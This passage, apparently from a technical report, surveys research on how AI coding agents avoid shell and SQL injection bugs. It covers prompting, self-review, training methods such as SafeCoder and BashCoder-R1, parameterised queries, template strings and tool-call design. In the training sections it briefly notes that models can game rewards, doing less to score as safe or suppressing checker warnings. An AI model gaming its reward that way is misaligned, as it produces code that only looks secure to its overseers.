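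The study has no separate injection results for each level, although about a fifth of its distinct prompts concern injection. It also has none for its test of a ready-made "security skill", a set of security instructions for OpenAI's Codex application. The skill raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 78.7% to 83.8%, and the number of secure programs from 605 to 640 out of 730.

### Naming the danger

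Ma and colleagues found a much larger effect with prompts that gave more specific guidance. In their published example, the plain prompt already includes a general request for secure code, and the security-aware version adds a list of risks common in Python, beginning with command injection.

The security-aware prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code in all eight models, by 37% (Qwen3-4B) to 45% (Claude Sonnet 4). Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If they are relative, the rate still fell by at least 20 points in every model, because it started above 56% in each. Experts made the final judgement on each program with help from static analysis and GPT-5. They report no functional tests, so some of the safer programs may not have worked.

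The guidance helped least when the user's request itself conflicted with security, for instance by asking the program to skip a certificate check. The net gain there fell to 12 points, and up to 19% of the paired samples went from secure to vulnerable. This need not mean that the guidance damaged secure programs. The researchers sampled each prompt several times at a high randomness setting and paired the outputs. In these tasks, 48% of programs were secure without the guidance, and a 12-point gain would leave 40% vulnerable with it. Pairing such programs at random would produce the same rate of apparent damage:

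```text
0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19
```

A user may not know which security weaknesses to warn a model about. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) therefore had eight older models identify them. Before writing each program, the model listed five weaknesses that the task might lead it to introduce, and the researchers added the list to the coding prompt. CodeQL then checked each program for the weakness its task targeted.

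GPT-4o benefited most. The share of its programs with the targeted weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on the largest of three benchmarks, and fell by 12.4 and 8.4 percentage points on the other two. The average improvement across all models and benchmarks was only 1.9 points, and GPT-3.5's share rose from 12.4% to 22.3% on one benchmark.

The difference depended largely on whether the list was accurate. On the largest benchmark, GPT-4o named and correctly described the targeted weakness in 754 tasks. CodeQL found that weakness in 13.9% of the programs GPT-4o wrote for those tasks without the list, and in none of the programs it wrote with the list. On SecurityEval, accurate lists lowered the rate by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the eight models, while lists that missed the weakness raised it by 3.4 points.

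This method seems to work well against injection. When the list was accurate, CodeQL found no operating-system command injection or cross-site scripting in GPT-4o's programs for tasks targeting those bugs. Yan and colleagues suggest that such bugs are easier to prevent because each fix needs only a small change in one place. CodeLlama 34B still had rates of 11.1% and 9.1%, so an accurate list isn't always enough for a weaker model. The breakdown doesn't give the rates without a list, and it omits SQL injection and log injection.

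### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Blain and Noiseux's models recognised their own mistakes in 70 of 89 flawed programs, but the rate varied by model. Mistral Large found all 17 of its flaws, and GPT-4o found 12 of 18. A coding request directs the model towards a feature, and the model evidently uses some of its knowledge only when a review request directs it towards security.

This suggests that a separate review could catch errors a model makes while writing. How useful it would be depends on how often the models raise false alarms, which the experiment did not measure. An agent that acted on false alarms would rewrite working code and might break it.

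The reviewer also has to fix the bugs it finds. Flood's highest prompting level asks the model to review its code and fix it, and seven of the nine models scored lower at that level than when given code examples. Flood warns that self-review "degrades OpenAI models by 83%", which means that their average gain over the baseline shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6, not that their code became 83% less secure.

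### Repairs that stop halfway

Rashidi's comparison of model code with Stack Overflow answers included a separate test of repair. Seven models were asked to fix 21 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. The researcher supplied the programs, so the models weren't repairing their own code. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the unsafe pattern and added the expected safe one. Of 131 repairs, 101 (77%) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 52% to 90%.

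Injection bugs were among the easier ones to repair. The published rates imply that the models correctly repaired 27 of 28 SQL queries, 10 of 13 shell commands and 5 of 7 cases of cross-site scripting. They repaired only 2 of 7 cases of path traversal in Python, where a file name leads outside the intended folder. As in the code that models wrote from scratch, using a standard safe call was easier than adding a check that the request didn't mention. The test didn't include log injection, which may be harder to repair than SQL injection because its fix is an added step.

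In 16% of the repairs, the model removed the unsafe pattern but did not add the right defence. Suppose a program counts the lines in a file by joining the file's name onto a shell command:

```python
subprocess.run("wc -l " + filename, shell=True)
```

A halfway repair could look like this:

```python
subprocess.run(("wc -l " + filename).split())
```

No shell reads the command any more, so a scanner that searches for `shell=True` would find nothing. But `split` divides the string at every space, and a file called `Annual report.pdf` still becomes two arguments. A complete repair keeps the name whole:

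```python
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", filename])
```

Rashidi used text patterns to score the models, so a model that used a different but valid defence would count as having stopped halfway, and one that used the expected function wrongly would count as successful. Nobody ran the repaired programs to check whether they still worked.

Yan and colleagues gave models warnings about their code from CodeQL, an external analysis tool, and every model then wrote fewer programs with the targeted weakness. GPT-4o's rate fell by 7.3 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Adding explanations of the warnings, written by GPT-4o, helped further on two of the three benchmarks, mainly for models that follow instructions well. However, CodeQL also checked the repairs, so any flaws it missed were neither reported to the models nor counted in the results.

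These studies concern programs, not one-off commands. After running a command to save a note, an agent could print the file and compare it with what the user wanted, which would expose a missing word or an unexpected timestamp. QuoteBench doesn't measure how well this works because it tests single attempts.

### Training on pairs of safe and unsafe code

Training changes what a model does without instructions, which have to be repeated for every task. SafeCoder, an early example that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, trains models on code changes in which programmers fixed security flaws. Each change provides an unsafe and a safe version of the same code, and the researchers added a description of the task to each pair.

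Most of the text in the two versions is identical, so the method trains the model only on the tokens that differ. For a token in the safe version, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is small when the model considers that token likely. For a token in the unsafe version, the loss is small when the model considers it unlikely:

```text
safe token:    loss = -log(P)
unsafe token:  loss = -log(1 - P)
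```

*P* is the probability that the model gives the token. If *P* is 0.8 for the token that starts appending a surname to a query, the loss is 1.61. If training lowers *P* to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The method teaches by example and doesn't run the code that the model writes. Reinforcement learning can instead score complete programs. Yan and colleagues describe one such system, SecureCode, which rewards a model for both function and security. It improved the model's coding practices but required expensive training and data labelling. A model rewarded only for security can become safer by doing less, as in the earlier case where a method for safer code produced a program unrelated to the task.

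### Rewarding clean Bash

Yu and colleagues introduced BashCoder-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write shell scripts, alongside BashBench. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three stages.

The first stage extends the model's original training with about 677,000 Bash scripts, with comments removed, and 300,000 other texts. The second uses 12,334 worked examples, each with a task, a written plan and a script. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the plans, which cover matters such as error handling and unusual input, and six experienced system administrators corrected them. Every script in this stage passes Bash's syntax check and ShellCheck.

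In the third stage, the model attempts 1,824 harder tasks and writes eight answers to each. Software scores every answer with this formula:

```text
reward = 0.3 × syntax + 0.5 × ShellCheck + 0.2 × format
```

Each term is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if Bash can parse the script, the second if ShellCheck reports nothing, and the third if a plan with at least three steps comes before the script. Yu and colleagues give the ShellCheck term the most weight because they consider a script that mishandles a file name with spaces more dangerous than one that doesn't start. The script that mishandles the file name may do half its work before anyone notices.

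The training then compares the eight answers with one another. Suppose all eight parse and have a proper plan, but six leave a variable unquoted. Those six earn 0.5, and the two clean ones earn 1.0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so the normalised scores are:

```text
clean script:       (1.0 - 0.625) / 0.217 = +1.73
unquoted variable:  (0.5 - 0.625) / 0.217 = -0.58
```

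The update makes the choices in the clean scripts more likely and those in the others less likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to quote variables without being given that rule. If all eight answers had the same fault, their scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The earlier stages therefore have to make clean scripts reasonably common.

After training, 79.3% of BashCoder-R1's longer scripts got a clean report from ShellCheck, compared with 63.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 58.7% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. For single-line commands, the rate was 96.0%, compared with 67.9% for DeepSeek. BashCoder-R1 also passed the functional tests on 93.9% of the longer tasks, slightly more than any of the other models discussed earlier, and tied for the top functional score on single-line tasks.

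That outcome was not guaranteed. The reward does not test whether a script works, so a script that does nothing could earn full marks. The training includes a small penalty for drifting from the model that the second stage produced, which may have helped prevent this. A script can also switch off individual ShellCheck warnings with a special comment, and the reward formula does not penalize this.

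ShellCheck is also used for both training and evaluation, so the increase in clean reports may overstate how much better the scripts handle data. BashBench's functional tests are too lenient to show whether it does. A stricter test would run the scripts on file names with spaces, line breaks and leading dashes, then check the final state as QuoteBench does.

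## How do interfaces that separate data from commands work, and what do they leave open?

An interface can prevent injection bugs by delivering data separately from the command, so that the command's parser never reads the data, or by keeping the two apart until a library escapes the data for the right parser. Neither method covers every part of a command, and later software can undo both by joining the command and data into a string again.

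### How a surname reaches PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its network protocol describes two forms of query. In the simple form, the client sends a single piece of text, which the server parses and runs immediately. A text value such as a surname is already inside that text, so the parser has to look for a quotation mark to find where the value ends.

The extended form has three steps. To look up O'Brien, the client first sends only this:

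```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = $1
```

The server first parses the query text and keeps the result as a prepared statement, in which `$1` stands for a missing value. The client then sends the seven characters of the surname O'Brien, and the server supplies them as the value of `$1`, a step called binding. Finally, the server runs the query. Because parsing finished before the surname arrived, the apostrophe cannot end a string in the query.

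Each message after the first begins with a type code and its length, so the server finds the end by counting bytes, not by looking for punctuation. A text value can contain any character except the zero byte. If the query compared `$1` with a column of numbers, the server would try to convert O'Brien to a number and report an error, but the structure of the query would stay the same.

C programs use the extended form through a function called `PQexecParams`. According to PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions*, its main advantage is avoiding "tedious and error-prone quoting and escaping". It also accepts only one SQL command per call, while the older `PQexec` accepts several, separated by semicolons.

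A programmer can still bypass the protection by accident. In Psycopg, the usual Python library for PostgreSQL, the safe and unsafe versions look very similar:

```python
sql = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = %s"

cur.execute(sql, (surname,))   # passes the surname separately
cur.execute(sql % surname)     # joins the surname to the query first
```

In the last line, Python builds an ordinary string before Psycopg receives anything, so the library can't separate the surname from the rest of the string. In Psycopg's *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, the example that stores the name O'Reilly has comments reminding programmers not to use the `%` operator or put quotation marks around the placeholder.

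### Templates that keep the pieces apart

Python programmers often insert values into text with an f-string, such as `f"Hello {name}"`. LWN, a news site about free software, notes that people are tempted to write SQL queries this way. Python joins an f-string's pieces into one string immediately, so the result has the same fault as the last line above.

Baker, van Rossum and colleagues (2024), in *PEP 750*, proposed an alternative that became part of Python 3.14. A template string, or t-string, looks almost identical but leaves the pieces separate:

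```python
query = t"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = {surname}"

query.strings   # ("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ", "")
query.values    # ("O'Brien",)
```

A t-string keeps fixed text separate from inserted values, and the library that receives it decides how to combine them. Psycopg has accepted t-strings since December 2025. It sends each value as a bound parameter where it can, and otherwise quotes and escapes it (Varrazzo, 2025, *Psycopg 3.3 released*).

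The second method is necessary for commands that PostgreSQL cannot parameterise. One is `NOTIFY`, which sends a message to other programs connected to the database. Psycopg's *Template string queries* writes it as follows:

```python
conn.execute(t"NOTIFY {channel:i}, {payload:l}")
```

In Psycopg, the letter `i` marks an identifier, such as a table name, and `l` marks a literal value. For the channel `foo.bar` and the message `O'Reilly`, the library produces `NOTIFY "foo.bar", 'O''Reilly'`. It puts the channel in double quotes because it is an identifier, and the message in single quotes because it is a literal.

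The same idea works for web pages. Baker and colleagues describe an `html` function that escapes each inserted value, so a comment containing `<b>` would appear on the page as the customer typed it. JavaScript has a similar feature, called a tagged template:

```js
html`<p>${comment}</p>`
```

JavaScript calls the function `html` and passes it the fixed pieces, `<p>` and `</p>`, separately from the comment. If the programmer leaves out `html`, the same line joins the pieces and the comment into an ordinary string.

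A template is only as safe as the function that processes it. Python doesn't require that function to escape anything, and Baker and colleagues show how to write one that gives the same result as an f-string. Still, Python doesn't allow code to add an ordinary string to a template with `+`, because it's unclear whether the string is fixed text or an inserted value.

Python's standard library does not yet offer this support for shell commands. Humrich and Coghlan (2025) proposed it in *PEP 787* but deferred the proposal to experiment with a separate library first. Under their design, `subprocess.run(t"cat {filename}")` would quote the file name and then split the line into a list of arguments, so `Annual report.pdf` would remain a single argument. A programmer could also send the quoted line to a shell, but the quoting follows Unix shell rules and isn't reliable in PowerShell or the Windows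 command prompt.

In the forum discussion of *PEP 787*, one participant doubted that adding templates to the existing functions would make programs safer, and preferred new functions that accept only templates. The existing functions would still run an f-string, and typing `f` instead of `t` is an easy mistake.

Type checkers, which examine a program before it runs, can catch some of these mistakes. A Python Enhancement Proposal introduces a type called `LiteralString` for text that comes only from the program's source code. If a database library accepts only this type, the checker reports any query that includes text from elsewhere, such as a surname. Python doesn't enforce these types at run time, so an agent that writes and runs a script gets no protection unless it runs a checker first.

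### Arguments, files and standard input

An argument vector protects text much as a bound parameter does. In the first section's example, Git received its commit message as one item in a list, and no shell had to parse the message to find where it ended.

Longer text can stay out of the arguments altogether. Standard input is a channel through which a program receives data after it starts, and Git can read a commit message from it:

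```python
subprocess.run(["git", "commit", "-F", "-"], input=message, text=True)
```

The `-F` option names the file that holds the message, and the dash after it means standard input. The message could be several pages long and contain any mixture of quotation marks.

An agent with a file-writing tool can keep data separate from commands without special software. It first writes the commit message to a file through a tool call that has separate fields for the file's name and contents. It then runs `git commit -F message.txt`, which contains nothing that needs quoting. This requires an extra call and leaves a file behind. Saving a whole command as a script relies on the same principle, and in QuoteBench it fixed every failure that the second parser had caused.

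A heredoc also feeds text to standard input, but the text is still part of the command that the shell parses. Even if the `EOF` marker is quoted, a line of the text containing only `EOF` would end the heredoc, and the shell would try to run the rest of the text as commands.

### The official case for safe defaults

In 2024, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, urged software companies to make these interfaces standard. Their alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, points out that the MySQL database has had prepared statements since 2004, yet companies still ship products with SQL injection bugs. The agencies ask companies to enforce parameterised queries through libraries that make the safe method the default and through automatic checks on new code, so that one programmer's mistake does not expose the data of millions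 of people.

In July, CISA (2024) announced a second alert, on operating-system commands. The *Secure by Design Alert*, from CISA and the FBI, gives the example of a program that creates a folder with a user-supplied name. It recommends calling Python's own `os.mkdir` function or, where no such function exists, starting the command with an argument vector. It also suggests that companies reject any new code that uses `shell=True` or passes a string to `subprocess.run`.

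The two alerts differ on cleaning the input, which means removing or changing suspicious characters. The SQL alert calls it brittle and hard to enforce, while the command alert recommends it alongside separation. A surname that the program passes separately needs no cleaning, but some checks remain useful for folder names. Given a name such as `../notes`, `os.mkdir` will create a folder outside the intended one, a risk that the command alert mentions in a footnote.

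Neither alert discusses AI agents, but the argument applies at least as well to agents, because a safe default prevents mistakes without relying on the model to avoid them each time.

### A database tool with one field

The designer of an agent's tool decides whether the model can use these protections. In Google Cloud's AlloyDB, a database compatible with PostgreSQL, agents can call a tool named `execute_sql`. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists its four fields, which are the server, the database, the SQL statement and an option to check the statement without running it. There is no field for parameters, so a model that looks up O'Brien has to write the escaped name into the statement itself:

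```json
{"sqlStatement": "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O''Brien'"}
```

The checking option would catch a missing escape, because the apostrophe would cause a syntax error. It would not catch a model that avoided the problem by dropping the apostrophe and searching for OBrien.

Google also publishes MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets developers define narrower tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models. In Google's *postgres-sql* documentation, the example tool looks up a flight by airline code and flight number. The developer writes the query once, with `$1` and `$2` for the values, and the model fills in two fields. A tool for the shop would look like this:

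```yaml
tools:
  find_customer:
    kind: postgres-sql
    source: shop-database
    statement: SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = $1
    description: Find customers by surname.
    parameters:
      - name: surname
        type: string
        description: The customer's surname
```

The model's request then contains only the name:

```json
{"tool": "find_customer", "surname": "O'Brien"}
```

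JSON has no special rule for apostrophes, so the model writes the name as it is. The Toolbox server decodes the request, binds the name to `$1`, and then follows the same three steps as before. The model can no longer write an SQL injection bug, because it writes no SQL. It can still get the data wrong, for instance by doubling the apostrophe as it would in SQL. The database would then search for a customer whose name contains two apostrophes, and find nobody.

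A third design keeps the free query but adds somewhere to put the values. A PostgreSQL server listed in Glama's *execute_sql* entry accepts an SQL string with placeholders and a separate list called `params`:

```json
{"sql": "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = $1",
 "params": ["O'Brien"]}
```

The model can write any query and still pass the surname as a parameter. It can also leave the parameter list unused and paste the surname into the query text. The server can't detect this, because a pasted value looks the same as a constant that was meant to be there.

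### Six agent systems

Tools that run shell commands could offer the same choice, but the ones that Li and colleagues surveyed mostly accept a single string. The first section described what six public systems do with a command. The survey also records whether the model writes the command as a plain reply or puts it in a field of a structured request:

| System | What the model supplies | What the harness does with it |
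|---|---|---|
| Codex | A command in a structured request | Passes it to a shell as an argument |
| LangChain | A command in a structured request | Writes it to a shell's input |
| OpenHands | A command in a structured request | Splits it into an argument vector and starts no shell |
| AutoGen | Code in a structured request | Saves it to a temporary file and runs the file |
| SWE-agent | A plain reply | Sends it to an open Bash session |
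| Terminal-Bench | A plain reply | Types it into an interactive terminal |

Four of the six use structured requests, but Codex and LangChain then pass the command to a shell, which parses it as it would a plain reply.

The model does not supply the list of arguments itself in any of the six. Even OpenHands has to split a string first, so if the model omits the quotation marks around `Annual report.pdf`, the file name would still become two arguments.

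Li and colleagues inspected only one or two source files from a specific version of each system. The same system may handle other commands differently, and later versions may have changed.

### Table names and sort orders

Bound parameters can replace only values. According to Google's documentation, they can't replace table names, column names or other parts of a query, because the server has to know these when it parses the query. A query that begins `SELECT * FROM $1` causes a syntax error.

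Sorting fails in a less obvious way. Suppose a tool lets the agent choose the order of the results:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers ORDER BY $1
```

If the agent supplies `surname`, PostgreSQL treats it as text rather than as a column name. It sorts every customer by the same word, which leaves them in no particular order, and reports no error.

One solution is to escape the name as an identifier. In Psycopg, `t"SELECT * FROM {table:i}"` turns the table name `Annual report` into `"Annual report"`, and a query can combine an escaped table name with bound values. Escaping guarantees that the database reads the whole text as one name, but the agent can still name a table it was not supposed to use.

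A list of permitted choices is stricter. In Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples*, a developer can declare a field as a reference to a column, which the software validates, or give a list of allowed values. Lists also work for sort directions, which are SQL keywords and so can be neither bound nor escaped:

```python
orders = {"name": "surname ASC", "newest": "created DESC"}
query = "SELECT * FROM customers ORDER BY " + orders[choice]
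```

The program joins two strings here, but the developer wrote both, and the agent's choice only selects one of them. A static analyser such as Bandit would probably flag the line anyway.

### File names that begin with a dash

An argument vector keeps a shell from misreading a file name, but the program that receives the name has a parser of its own. Most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a dash as an option. Suppose somebody is documenting a program's options and wants a folder for each one, including `--help`. On Linux, the three obvious ways to create it have different results:

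```python
subprocess.run(["mkdir", "--help"])         # prints instructions, creates nothing
subprocess.run(["mkdir", "--", "--help"])   # creates the folder
os.mkdir("--help")                          # creates the folder
```

The first call even reports success, because `--help` is a valid option that prints the instructions. The double dash in the second call marks the end of the options, so `mkdir` treats everything after it as a name. The third call doesn't start another program, and `os.mkdir` has no options that a name could be mistaken for.

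This is a good reason for the order of preference in the command alert. The alert's example of an argument vector, `["mkdir", user_input]`, has no double dash and relies on the programmer to clean the input first. Rejecting every name that starts with a dash would be safe but would also refuse legitimate folder names. Not every program recognises the double dash; `echo`, for example, prints it. A file named `--help` in the current folder can be written as `./--help`, which works with almost any program because the argument no longer starts with a dash.

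### Tools that join the fields again

A typed field protects the data only until it reaches the handler, the function that carries out the request. Consider a tool with one field for a commit message:

```python
def commit(message):
    subprocess.run(f'git commit -m "{message}"', shell=True)
```

The model fills in the message and the server decodes it, both correctly, but the handler then builds the same naive command as in the first section, and the shell runs `date`. A better model wouldn't help. If the model added backslashes to protect the message, they would become part of the text once somebody repaired the handler.

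Google's Toolbox documents an option that joins text in this way. Besides ordinary parameters, a developer can define `templateParameters`, which the server inserts into the statement before the database parses it. Google's example uses one for the table name:

```yaml
statement: SELECT * FROM {{.tableName}}
```

This gets around the restriction on binding names, and it works for a table called `flights`. With a table called `Annual report`, the statement becomes `SELECT * FROM Annual report`. PostgreSQL interprets this as a query on the table `annual`, with `report` as a temporary name for it. If a table called `annual` exists, the agent gets the wrong data and no error.

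Google warns that template parameters make a tool more vulnerable to SQL injection, and recommends using only basic parameters. The developer can tell the two apart in the tool's definition, but they can look the same in the model's request because both can be fields of type `string`. A typed interface is therefore not by itself evidence that the data stays separate from the command, so somebody has to read the handler or test it with a name that contains an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

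Web addresses cause the same problem. In *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, Poehnelt describes `gws`, a command-line program for Google's office applications that he designed mainly for agents. He says agents sometimes add extra text to a file's identifier, as in `fileId?fields=name`. If a handler joined that to a web address, everything after the question mark would become an instruction to the server. `gws` rejects identifiers that contain a question mark and encodes special characters when it builds the address.

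It also has a check that rejects control characters, including line breaks. The check suits an identifier, but on the text of a note it would reject anything with more than one line.

### Fields that hold a program

Some fields, such as the `sqlStatement` field of Google Cloud's tool and the `command` field of a shell tool, are supposed to contain instructions. Declaring such a field as a string does not separate the instructions from the data inside it.

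Less obvious cases include search patterns and spreadsheet formulas. If a search tool passes its `query` field to `grep`, the text is treated as a regular expression, and a search for "3.5" goes wrong as described earlier. The handler could use `grep -F`, which treats the pattern as plain text, but then the agent couldn't search with regular expressions. Separate fields for plain text and regular expressions, or a switch between them, would make the choice explicit.

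Poehnelt recommends that command-line programs accept a complete JSON object instead of many separate options. A model can write JSON that matches the service's own format, he argues, "with no translation loss". This is true of the JSON, but his examples place it between single quotation marks in a shell command. With O'Brien in the title of a new spreadsheet, such a command would be:

```bash
gws sheets spreadsheets create --json '{"properties": {"title": "O'Brien's budget"}}'
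```

The two apostrophes balance, as they did in the Git message, so the shell removes them and the program receives valid JSON. The new spreadsheet is called "OBriens budget".

`gws` can also run as an MCP server, which accepts the same data in a structured request without a shell. Poehnelt considers this worthwhile for any program built around a structured web service, partly because it eliminates shell escaping.

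### What fixed operations give up

`find_customer` can find O'Brien, but it can't list the customers in Cork who have ordered nothing since June. A developer would have to write another tool for that, and for any other question the existing tools don't cover. Google's Toolbox includes a tool that runs any SQL statement, but according to the *postgres-execute-sql* documentation, it is meant for assisting developers with a person in the loop and shouldn't be used for production agents.

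The loss is greater for a shell, which is useful mainly because it can combine programs. This command sorts a list, removes the duplicates and saves the result:

```bash
sort names.txt | uniq > unique.txt
```

An argument vector starts one program, so it can't express pipes (`|`) or redirection (`>`). The program would also receive `*.txt` as those five characters instead of a list of matching files. The harness would have to connect the programs and expand the file names itself. Li and colleagues tried replacing shell commands with typed operations, but only on the six of QuoteBench's 14 task families that suited such operations.

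A shell tool could keep most of its generality by separating only the data. Bash can receive extra arguments after a command string. It treats the first as a name to use in error messages, and makes the second available as `$1`. A tool could have one field for the command and another for the values:

```json
{"command": "git commit -m \"$1\" && git log -1",
 "values": ["Fix `date` parsing in O'Brien's report"]}
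```

The harness would start Bash with an argument vector that contains both, using `bash` again as the name:

```python
subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", command, "bash", *values])
```

Bash parses the command before it fills in `$1`, so it doesn't look for backticks or quotation marks in the value. The agent can still use pipes, loops and redirection. Passing a value this way is the shell's equivalent of a query with a `params` list, and it has the same weakness, since the model has to choose to use it. The model must also put quotation marks around `$1`, or Bash will split the value at its spaces. If a second parser then reads the value, the problems described earlier return.

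For operations that an agent performs constantly, such as writing a file or recording a change in Git, a fixed tool has little downside because the developer knows in advance which fields it needs. For everything else, a general tool with a separate place for values makes more sense. But many agents will also have a shell, where the model can still write `git commit -m` even when a commit tool is available. To rule out the bug, a developer must also keep the model from composing such commands in the shell.

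## Do agents make fewer errors with structured tools?

Structured tools can prevent some injection bugs, but agents that use them don't consistently make fewer errors overall. When a separate field keeps data away from the shell, the agent can still put the wrong text in that field or need an operation that no tool offers. Most experiments count completed tasks or failed calls, so their results don't separate injection bugs from other mistakes.

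### Plain commands and providers' shell tools

Model providers offer shell tools that take a command as a field in a structured request. Li and colleagues tested whether six models write better commands through these tools than as plain replies. Their software extracted the command from each request and ran it the same way it ran the plain replies. The success rates below are for Linux and cover three attempts at each QuoteBench task at every reasoning setting. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, from a plain reply to the shell tool.

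| Model | Plain reply | Shell tool | Change on Linux | Change on a Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2% | 97.4% | -0.8 | -0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 97.1% | -2.1 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9% | 94.3% | -2.5 | -1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% | -3.8 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% | -10.0 | -4.0 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. For each model, Li and colleagues tested whether the changes were consistently in one direction across the 14 task families, then corrected for having tested six models. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.19, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without the correction it would have been about 0.03, but there is roughly a one in six chance that at least one of six models would have a p-value that low even if the tool made no difference.

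The results also differed by operating system. All the commands came from sessions on a Mac, and the researchers then ran them unchanged on Linux. On the Mac, the six models together passed 97.0% of the time with the shell tool and 96.8% with plain replies. On Linux, the figures were 94.9% and 97.3%. Most of the extra failures on Linux were commands that stopped with an error other than a syntax error, which suggests that the cause was options that work on only one of the two systems rather than bad quoting.

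Commands sent through the tool had fewer syntax errors than plain replies (9 compared with 31 on the Mac). But slightly more of them exited with code zero and left the wrong result (62 compared with 48). In another 20 cases the model failed to make a single valid tool call, an error that can't occur with plain replies.

### What a valid tool call guarantees

As the Git message showed, a valid tool call can contain a faulty command. A shell tool's definition normally requires only that the `command` field contain a string, as both of these requests do:

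```json
{"command": "printf '%s\\n' 'Run `date` to check the clock' > note.txt"}
{"command": "echo \"Run `date` to check the clock\" > note.txt"}
```

The first saves the note and the second saves the time, but a JSON parser accepts both.

Stricter checking of the request does not change this. In strict mode, the software that runs the model prevents it from producing a request that doesn't match the tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number 2 but might otherwise receive the word "two". Strict mode would accept both commands above because both are strings.

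Strict mode does help with malformed requests, which can occur even when the data in them is correct. In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher investigated why newer Claude models sometimes failed to edit files through a coding agent called Pi. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Ronacher's *Better Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the requests. In the failed calls he inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the last byte. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when he continued one user's long session, but never on a fresh request to edit a file. Older Claude models didn't have the problem, and strict mode eliminated it in his runs.

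Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models with Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code silently discards unknown fields, so a model trained with it would not be penalized for inventing them. He had no access to the training, so this remains a hypothesis. If he is right, a well-designed tool can still cause errors if it differs from the tools a model was trained with.

JSON itself may also cause errors, because the model has to escape text correctly inside it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that mistakes become more likely in long inputs, such as hundreds of lines of code. OpenAI therefore added tools that accept plain text. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5 scored about the same with plain-text tools as with JSON tools. OpenAI gives no error rate for escaping, but any errors evidently had little effect on that score. OpenAI's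 *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* still uses plain text for the file-editing tool and instructs the model not to wrap the edit in JSON. The guide's standard prompt also tells the model to use a dedicated tool, where one exists, instead of a shell command.

The instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Define tools* tell Claude models to write string values "as is" and to use JSON only for lists and objects. The model would then have to escape a commit message inside a list, but not one in its own top-level field. That is a reason to give long text its own top-level field, although Anthropic publishes no comparison of the two designs.

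The same data can also be escaped in different ways. In JSON, `"notes/june"` and `"notes\/june"` represent the same text. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* warns that Claude versions differ in how they escape slashes and some other characters, so a harness should decode a request before comparing it with anything.

A model can also apply an escape in the wrong place. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models 309 tasks that required calling functions with the right arguments. The models either made ordinary JSON calls or wrote a Python script that called the same functions. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did 20 to 27 points worse. JSON uses `\n` for a line break, and these three models left those two characters in the script itself:

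```text
import json\nfrom stubs import circumference
```

Any script longer than one line failed with a Python syntax error. Patel and colleagues suggest that newer training fixed this, but GPT-5.4-mini made the mistake even though it is newer than GPT-5, which didn't.

Their scores would not reveal many injection bugs, because the scoring software removes punctuation before comparing a model's arguments with the correct ones. For example, it would accept OBrien when the correct answer is O'Brien.

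### A pilot of typed operations

A model using a shell tool still has to write a whole command. Typed operations add more structure by having the model choose an operation, such as writing a file, and supply the name and contents separately. Li and colleagues tested this approach with two models on 18 unpublished tasks. The models completed 25 of 36 attempts with typed operations and 35 of 36 with ordinary Bash.

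The most common error involved the markers that show where the data begins and ends in each QuoteBench task. The models copied the markers into the data, as in this invented example:

```json
{"operation": "write_file", "path": "note.txt",
 "content": "⟨⟨Run `date` to check the clock⟩⟩"}
```

The tool writes exactly what it receives, so the backticks stay in the file and `date` never runs. This prevents the injection bug, but the file is still wrong because the markers don't belong in it. Ten of the 11 failures were wrong final states, and only one was a runtime failure. Typed operations therefore don't remove the need to check results.

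The pilot is weak evidence against typed tools in general. Most users don't put special markers around their text, so an agent would seldom have the chance to make this mistake in practice. The prompt for typed operations also asked the models to preserve every literal character, which may have encouraged them to keep the markers. And the models had seen a lot of Bash in training but had presumably never used these operations. Li and colleagues call the pilot exploratory. They do not report how many failures had each cause, so there is no way to tell what the score would have been without the markers.

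### Direct arguments and the software behind them

A larger experiment favours direct arguments. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 135 problems that each required three to seven tool calls, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. In 130 of the problems, a value needed quoting if used in a shell. In one condition, the models supplied the values as JSON arguments. In another, they wrote shell commands, which the harness saved to a file so that Bash would read them unaltered.

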